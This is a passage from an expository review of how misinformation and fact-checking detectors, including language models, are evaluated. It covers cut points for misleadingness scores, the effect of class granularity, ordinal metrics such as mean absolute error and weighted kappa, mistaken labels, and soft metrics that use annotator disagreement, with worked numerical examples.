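The test covered only 146 questions, and current models would almost certainly do better than T5-3B. But the gap between the columns would probably persist, because implied questions often depend on facts that aren't in the claim. A program has no basis for generating a question about a new fire station until it has evidence that one exists. Searching for evidence before writing the questions may therefore help, and Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for questions that depend on context.

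It is also hard to know when to stop adding implied claims. The sentence about the fire station could imply that the area had no fire cover, that the council was saving money, or that the injuries were the council's fault. A program that adds every possible implication will end up refuting things that no reader would have concluded. Even when pairs of annotators could see the fact-checker's paragraph, on average 18.4% of one annotator's questions had no counterpart in the other's set.

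### Ranking information by reliability

La Barbera and colleagues propose replacing verdicts with a ranking. A system would receive a claim or a question and return a list of documents, such as news reports, policy statements and expert analyses, ranked by relevance and reliability. Reliability includes the credibility of a document's source and the accuracy of its content. Someone who searched for the number of people hurt at Northgate might get the hospital's statement first, a local newspaper's report second, and the post much further down.

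A mixed post can then have a different rank for each question. La Barbera and colleagues describe a medical search system that checks only the claims in a document that are relevant to the user's query, because web pages often mix accurate and misleading content. A similar system could rank the Northgate post fairly high for someone who asks whether there was a fire and low for someone who asks how many people were hurt, a distinction that a fixed label can't make.

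La Barbera and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but point to a health misinformation competition that ran at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) from 2019 to 2022, where systems had to rank documents by credibility and correctness as well as topic. They concede that researchers use terms such as "credibility" and "reliability" inconsistently, and that a system may find no support for a statement only because its database is incomplete. Another weakness is that a ranking is relative, so one document still comes first even if every document about a rumour is wrong.

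Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, rank the posts in a social-media feed. They define a post's credibility $c$ as the probability that a randomly chosen person would judge it not to be misinformation, so a credibility of 0.5 means people would be evenly divided. They estimate $c$ from Community Notes, users' ratings of those notes, and a verdict from a language model that has searched the news.

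Their program then looks for a new order $\sigma$ of the feed that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i |i - \sigma(i)| \;-\; \sum_i q_i\, c_{\sigma(i)}$$

The first sum is the total number of places that posts move from the platform's original order. In the second, $q_i$ is the probability that the user scrolls as far as position $i$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving a post.

Suppose the first post has a credibility of 0.3 and the second 0.9, and the user sees the first position with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.64. Swapping the posts raises the second sum from 0.816 to 0.912. Each post moves one place, so the penalty for the swap is $2\alpha$, and the program makes the swap if $\alpha$ is below 0.048. A mixed post moves down a little without anyone having to assign it a class.

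In simulated feeds of 50 posts, the method came within 7% of the best possible trade-off between credibility and the original ranking. The team measured credibility with the same scores the program used to sort the posts, so this is good evidence that the sorting works, but not that users would see less misinformation.

To test the language models' verdicts, they also needed a cut point between accurate claims and misinformation. They collected 1,165 PolitiFact claims, about 200 for each of the six ratings, and tried every possible cut point. All seven systems matched the labels best when Half True counted as misinformation, although researchers usually count it as accurate.

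### Where to cut a misleadingness score

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examines how users behave after X displays a note on one of their posts. The study used GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, to score about 2.57 million posts from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). The model's instructions mention factual errors, missing context, unverified claims and satire that readers might take literally, so a single score covers several unrelated faults.

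They tested the scores on 2,159 claims from PolitiFact, and repeated the test with the full-sized GPT-5.4.

| PolitiFact rating | Claims | Mean score, GPT-5.4 mini | Mean score, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.656 | 0.369 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.763 | 0.545 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.873 | 0.774 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.918 | 0.895 |

The average scores are in the right order, but they can't be taken literally. GPT-5.4 mini gave True claims an average of 0.656, so a cut point of 0.5 would probably flag most of them as misleading. Chuai and colleagues instead chose a cut point for each model near the bottom of the likely range for its average Mostly False score. In the next table, "false" includes Mostly False and "true" includes Mostly True.

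| Rule | Recall on false claims | Recall on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, cut at 0.86 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4, cut at 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.657 |
| Flag no claim | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Raising a model's cut point makes it flag fewer claims, so its recall on true claims rises or stays the same, while its recall on false claims falls or stays the same. Even at 0.86, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 48% of the true claims. GPT-5.4 had a better balance between the two recalls, but Chuai and colleagues report only one cut point for each model, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the cut point.

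Both cut points are well above the middle of the scale, as was the cut point of 71 that worked best for GPT-4's truth scores. Neither can be transferred to another model. If the full-sized and mini versions of GPT-5.4 both gave the Northgate post a score of 0.8, it would count as misleading only under the full-sized model's cut point.

The PolitiFact data, as listed, contain no Half True claims. The average score for such claims would probably fall between the averages for Mostly True and Mostly False, which for GPT-5.4 mini means between 0.763 and 0.873. The cut point of 0.86 is in that range, so the test omits the claims for which the exact cut point matters most.

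Chuai and colleagues also chose the cut points on the same claims they used to measure recall, which usually makes results look better. But the cut at 0.86 did about as well on 200 posts that people had labelled true or false, with a macro-F1 of 0.728, against 0.698 on the PolitiFact claims.

The same cut misses quite a few posts that X users found misleading. Posts with a displayed note had an average score of 0.732, so at least 15% of them scored below 0.86, and the real share is probably much higher. Posts with neither a displayed note nor one awaiting more ratings averaged 0.467. The scores can therefore distinguish groups of posts on average, and Chuai and colleagues mainly use them that way. They describe the posts above the cut as "model-classified content" rather than verified misinformation.

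## How to measure detectors when some content is partly true

GPT-3 matched PolitiFact's verdict on nearly 70% of claims when researchers merged the ratings into true and false. With all six ratings, its accuracy ranged from 10% on True claims to 47% on Mostly True ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) cite both results in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. GPT-3 had no less information about the claims in the six-rating test, so much of the difference must come from how it was tested.

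### Scores from two, three and five classes

*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* illustrates this effect by scoring the same models on the same 17,856 PolitiFact claims with different numbers of classes. The five-class version merges Pants on Fire with False. The three-class version also merges Mostly True with True and Mostly False with False, and the two-class version then counts Half True as true. The table gives accuracy for the best model, Llama 3.3 70B with evidence from a web search. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

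| | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Random guesses in the right proportions | 50.1% | 37.1% | 21.3% |
| Always choosing the largest class | 52.7% | 47.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama's accuracy divided by that of random guesses | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Share of the largest-class baseline's errors that Llama avoids | 44% | 22% | 16% |

The model looks best with two classes by raw accuracy and by the share of errors avoided, but best with five classes when compared with random guessing. No single correction for chance makes the three scores comparable. (The two-class accuracy is also slightly uncertain. The paper gives a micro-F1 of 0.747 for the same run, and the two figures should be equal when every claim gets exactly one label.)

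A fairer comparison takes a detector's answers on the finest scale and then merges them into the coarser classes, as Pelrine and colleagues did with LIAR. That detector and a binary one can then be scored on the same two-label test, against the same baselines.

Labels also tend to contain more errors when there are more classes. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about cancer, agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.85 on whether a post contained misinformation, but at most 0.68 on six finer questions. Part of that drop comes from kappa itself, which can be low when one label is much more common than the others. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to this problem, was 0.79 on the finer question with the highest agreement.

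Errors also tend to cluster around the partly true class. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, compares automatic four-class labels with a human consensus on 300 claims. The two matched on 90.3%. The boundary of partial support was slightly different in the automatic labels, and human annotators also needed to discuss their answers near that boundary. Even a perfect detector would lose points on such claims, but it would lose fewer on a two-label test that put both sides of the boundary in the same class.

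A six-class score can also be higher than a two-class score for reasons unrelated to the classes. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models on PolitiFact's six ratings. The standard models had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when given only the claim and its source. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict.

### Leaving out the middle class

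Suppose a feed has 100 posts, of which 30 are true, 40 partly true and 30 false. A program gives each post a score that averages 1 for true posts, 0 for partly true ones and −1 for false ones. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

If a researcher drops the partly true posts and cuts the scale at 0, the program will label about 84% of the remaining 60 posts correctly. If the researcher keeps all 100 posts and cuts the scale at −0.5 and 0.5, the program will label about 57% of them correctly. Its scores are no worse, but it now also has to recognise the partly true posts, whose scores overlap with those of both other groups.

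In the test, 84% of the posts that the two-label version labelled true were true, but that figure would be a poor guide to its performance on the full feed. There, it would label about 50 posts true, of which 25 would be true, 20 partly true and five false.

Including mixed claims also changes the chance level. Thibault and colleagues calculated the macro-F1 of random guesses made in proportion to class frequencies. On LIAR-New, it was 0.50 with only true and false claims and 0.32 with mixed claims included.

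A test without a middle class can still show whether a detector separates clear falsehoods from clear truths. Running the finished detector on the partly true items as well, and reporting how many it labels true and how many false, could make the test much more informative. Readers could then judge how the detector would behave on a feed with more or fewer such posts.

In *The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) reviewed 248 papers on misinformation detection. Of those that reported performance, about 70% gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task, but the test data often differed from the content platforms have to deal with.

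### Two detectors with 70% accuracy

Keeping the middle class raises another problem, because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose two detectors label the same 100 posts:

| Correct label | Detector A's answers | Detector B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| True (30 posts) | 15 true, 15 partly true | 15 true, 15 false |
| Partly true (40 posts) | 40 partly true | 40 partly true |
| False (30 posts) | 15 false, 15 partly true | 15 false, 15 true |

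Detectors A and B both make 30 errors, but A's errors are always one step from the correct label, while B labels true posts false and false posts true. Most people would rather use A.

Mean absolute error takes this into account. Number the classes 0 (false), 1 (partly true) and 2 (true), and let $y_i$ be the correct class of post $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the detector's answer. For $n$ posts,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

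A's 30 errors of one step give $30/100 = 0.30$, and B's 30 errors of two steps give $60/100 = 0.60$. Lower is better.

Quadratically weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that squares the size of each error and corrects for chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of posts with correct class $i$ and detector answer $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, which is the total for class $i$ times the total for answer $j$, divided by $n$. A perfect detector scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0.

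For A, the upper sum is $30 \times 1 = 30$. If A assigned the same set of answers to posts at random, the sum would average 90, so its weighted kappa is $1 - 30/90 = 0.67$. For B, the upper sum is $30 \times 4 = 120$ and the random average is also 120, so its weighted kappa is 0.

The next table adds a program that calls every post partly true.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Always "partly true" |
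|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have nearly the same macro-F1, and B scores slightly higher on unweighted kappa. A scores clearly better on the two measures that use distance, but these give B the same score as a program that ignores the posts. That understates B's performance, because B recognises every partly true post, though it does no better than a coin toss on the other 60. So it makes sense to report a distance measure together with macro-F1 or, better still, the full table of answers.

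Coutinho (2019) applied this idea to LIAR in the master's dissertation *Evaluation of Machine Learning Classifiers in Ordinal Multiclass Fake News Detection Scenario*. Coutinho warns that accuracy alone can mislead when classes have an order, and also measures how far wrong answers fall from the correct rating.

### When distance is the wrong measure

Mean absolute error and weighted kappa make sense only if the classes have an order. They would be meaningless for Fakeddit's types of misinformation, because someone would first have to decide how far satire is from manipulated content. CT-FAN's class "other" causes the same problem, so a researcher could measure distance among the dataset's three truth classes but would have to report results for "other" separately.

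Even when classes are ordered, the steps between them may not be equal. Bayiz and colleagues number PolitiFact's ratings from 0 to 5, which is harmless for finding a cut point. If someone used those numbers to compute mean absolute error, confusing False with Pants on Fire would count as much as confusing Half True with Mostly True. But Pants on Fire claims differ from False ones in being ridiculous, not less accurate, which is why *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* merges the two ratings.

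Both measures also penalize calling a false post true as much as calling a true post false, though a platform that removes posts may care far more about one of these errors. In weighted kappa, researchers can replace $(i-j)^2$ with their own penalties, but they should choose them before seeing the results.

### How a scoring rule changed a ranking

The Fake News Challenge of 2017 is an older example of how much a detector's score depends on the measure. Its four stance classes have no single order, so a distance measure would not have suited them. The organisers instead gave a detector 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether an article was related to a headline. For related articles, it could earn another 0.75 points for choosing correctly among "agree", "disagree" and "discuss".

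The organisers designed the scoring rule to keep the many easy unrelated pairs from dominating the score, but it did not correct for "discuss" being much more common than "agree" and "disagree". Hanselowski and colleagues reran the three best entries and scored them with macro-F1.

| Entry | Official score | Macro-F1 | F1 on "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, ranked first | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
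| Athene, ranked second | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| UCL Machine Reading, ranked third | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.114 |
| "Discuss" for every related pair | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Five people's combined answers | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

A program that recognised every unrelated pair and answered "discuss" to all the others would have won the competition. With macro-F1 it falls well behind the real entries, and Athene moves into first place. (Athene was Hanselowski's own team, though macro-F1 is a standard measure and a reasonable choice here.)

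The official score also made the task look nearly solved. The best entries were within 0.04 of the human result by that score, but 0.15 below it by macro-F1. Most of the macro-F1 gap comes from "disagree", the rarest class.

### Graded scores and hedging

Some recent benchmarks use a continuous scale instead of classes. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) scores claims from −1 to 1 for "integrity", meaning whether a claim is acceptable as presented. A claim's integrity is its lowest score on three properties: whether the text is true, whether any image or video appears in its proper context, and whether the claim leaves out something crucial. This works well for the sentence about the closed fire station, which would score high on the first property and low on the third.

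A score in the middle of the scale means there isn't enough information to judge the claim, not that the claim is half true. A partly true claim should score near −1 if it is clearly flawed. The benchmark therefore measures how confidently and correctly a model decides whether a claim is acceptable, rather than how much of the claim is true.

Rothermel and colleagues mainly use mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's scores and the correct ones. They also report mean absolute error, and accuracy after dividing the scale into three equal parts. The table compares two models on claims from the first quarter of 2026.

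| Model | Web search | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.453 | 0.471 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0.632 | 0.409 | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.183 | 0.221 | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.275 | 0.237 | 90.5% |

Without search, Claude has the lower squared error but is almost 20 percentage points less accurate, probably because it gave more cautious scores. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to a claim's correct score being 1 and a 30% chance to its being −1. If it answers 1, its expected squared error is $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$. If it gives the more cautious answer of 0.4, its expected squared error is 0.84. Absolute error reverses the order, with an expected error of 0.6 for answering 1 and 0.84 for answering 0.4.

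Squared error is therefore suitable if confident mistakes are especially harmful, such as when a platform shows the score to readers. A platform that needs an immediate decision on every claim might prefer the more accurate model. With search, Claude leads on both error measures and Gemini is still slightly more accurate, so the choice matters much less.

### When the label is wrong and the reasoning is right

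All these measures assume the label is correct. Thibault and colleagues tested that assumption on LIAR-New, using 100 predictions by GPT-4 with web search that contradicted the dataset's label. Two of the researchers compared GPT-4's explanation for each prediction with PolitiFact's article and judged the prediction wrong, not wrong, or open to interpretation.

They initially agreed on 60 of the 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.36, and settled the rest by discussion. They ultimately judged the reasoning valid in 55 cases, invalid in 30 and uncertain in 15, so more than half of the "errors" were not clearly errors.

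They also read 100 predictions that matched the label. Both judged 76 valid and only one invalid. If a detector matched 70% of the labels and the same proportions held, its error rate would be 30%, but its reasoning would be clearly invalid on only about 10% of the statements ($0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01$).

The results on other datasets were similar, though the annotators did not hold a discussion to settle disagreements. Both accepted the reasoning behind 38 of 100 apparent errors on FEVER and 39 of 70 on MM-COVID, a dataset of claims about the pandemic.

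Some of the contradictions came from timing. In April 2022, PolitiFact gave a Mostly True rating to a claim that inflation had risen in every month of Biden's presidency. GPT-4 used data from January 2024 and classified the claim as false. Others came from wording. One dataset labelled "These are 6 of the main differences between flu and coronavirus" as true, but the system generated the objection that the differences cannot be limited to six.

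A partly true class would not fix these cases. The claim about inflation was nearly right on one date and wrong on another, so "half true" would not describe it on either date. A single label, whether from a set of two or six, records one reading of a claim at one time. Thibault and colleagues conclude that agreement with such labels gives a reasonable lower bound on the performance of a system that explains its answers, but a very poor upper bound.

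The experiment has weaknesses. The annotators saw the system's explanation before judging it, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. "Not wrong" is also a lenient standard, since an explanation may contain no error and still miss the most important problem with a claim.

Thibault and colleagues also tried to automate the judgement. They gave GPT-4 the detector's explanation and the fact-checker's article, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the two contradicted each other. A score of 3 or less counted as valid reasoning. The resulting labels agreed with the human judgements 68% of the time, and asking GPT-4 for a plain yes or no worked equally well.

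The 68% agreement is a weak result. Leaving out the uncertain cases, people had judged 55 of 85 explanations valid, so a program that always answered "valid" would agree with them 65% of the time. Thibault and colleagues also chose the cut point that gave the best result on the same data. They note that 68% is higher than the 60% on which the two people first agreed, but the people had three options and the contradiction score had only two. They advise against using the score as a main measure. They recommend that researchers read at least 25 of a detector's correct answers and 25 of its incorrect ones, which takes little time and would have exposed many of these problems.

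### Scoring against the spread of answers

If annotators disagree about a post, a researcher can keep all their answers instead of choosing one. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this approach, calls accuracy, precision and recall "hard" metrics because they require a single correct label. "Soft" metrics compare the detector's probabilities with the distribution of the annotators' answers.

One common soft metric is cross-entropy. If a share $q_k$ of the annotators chose class $k$ and the detector gave that class a probability of $p_k$, the loss for the post is

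$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose six of ten annotators call the Northgate post partly true and four call it false. One detector gives these labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Both are correct according to the majority label. The first detector's soft loss is 0.67, the lowest possible for this post. The second's is 1.58, because it gives "false" a very low probability even though four annotators chose it.

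Soft metrics can reward a detector for vague predictions. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tests models on tweets that may contain enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. The task resembles detecting misleading omissions, because readers have to supply something the text leaves out. A model that predicts about 0.5 for every tweet scores well on the contested ones because the annotators were evenly divided on them. The paper therefore adds a measure that uses only the tweets on which the annotators were unanimous, and such a model scores zero on it. It also cites earlier research in which models ranked differently depending on the soft metric.

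A method that predicts the most common label well may not predict how annotators will divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares asking a language model to state the percentage for each label with asking it for a label many times and counting the answers. The stated percentages matched the annotators' disagreement better, while the repeated answers were better at predicting the majority label.

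A detector should predict only some of the disagreement between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the task of labelling claims true, false or unverifiable to separate several causes of disagreement. A claim may be ambiguous, an annotator may have a lasting habit or lack expertise, or the same annotator may answer differently when tired. A detector should reflect the ambiguity of the Northgate post, but not the effects of an annotator's tiredness. Separating these causes requires several people to label the same posts, and preferably some people to label the same post twice.

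*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) accounts for disagreement between fact-checkers when estimating how common misinformation is. Junior fact-checkers labelled the posts, and senior colleagues reviewed some of them. The researchers counted how often the review changed each label, then used those rates to correct the labels on posts that only a junior fact-checker had seen.

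For example, suppose junior fact-checkers call 200 of 1,000 posts misinformation. If reviews usually confirm 80% of those labels and move 10% of the other posts into the misinformation class, the corrected estimate is $160 + 80 = 240$ posts. The rates are uncertain, so the estimate should come with a range. Researchers could also calculate a range for a detector's accuracy by scoring it repeatedly against labels drawn according to these rates. But the method treats the label after review as correct, so it can account for junior fact-checkers' mistakes but not for posts on which experienced fact-checkers would still disagree.
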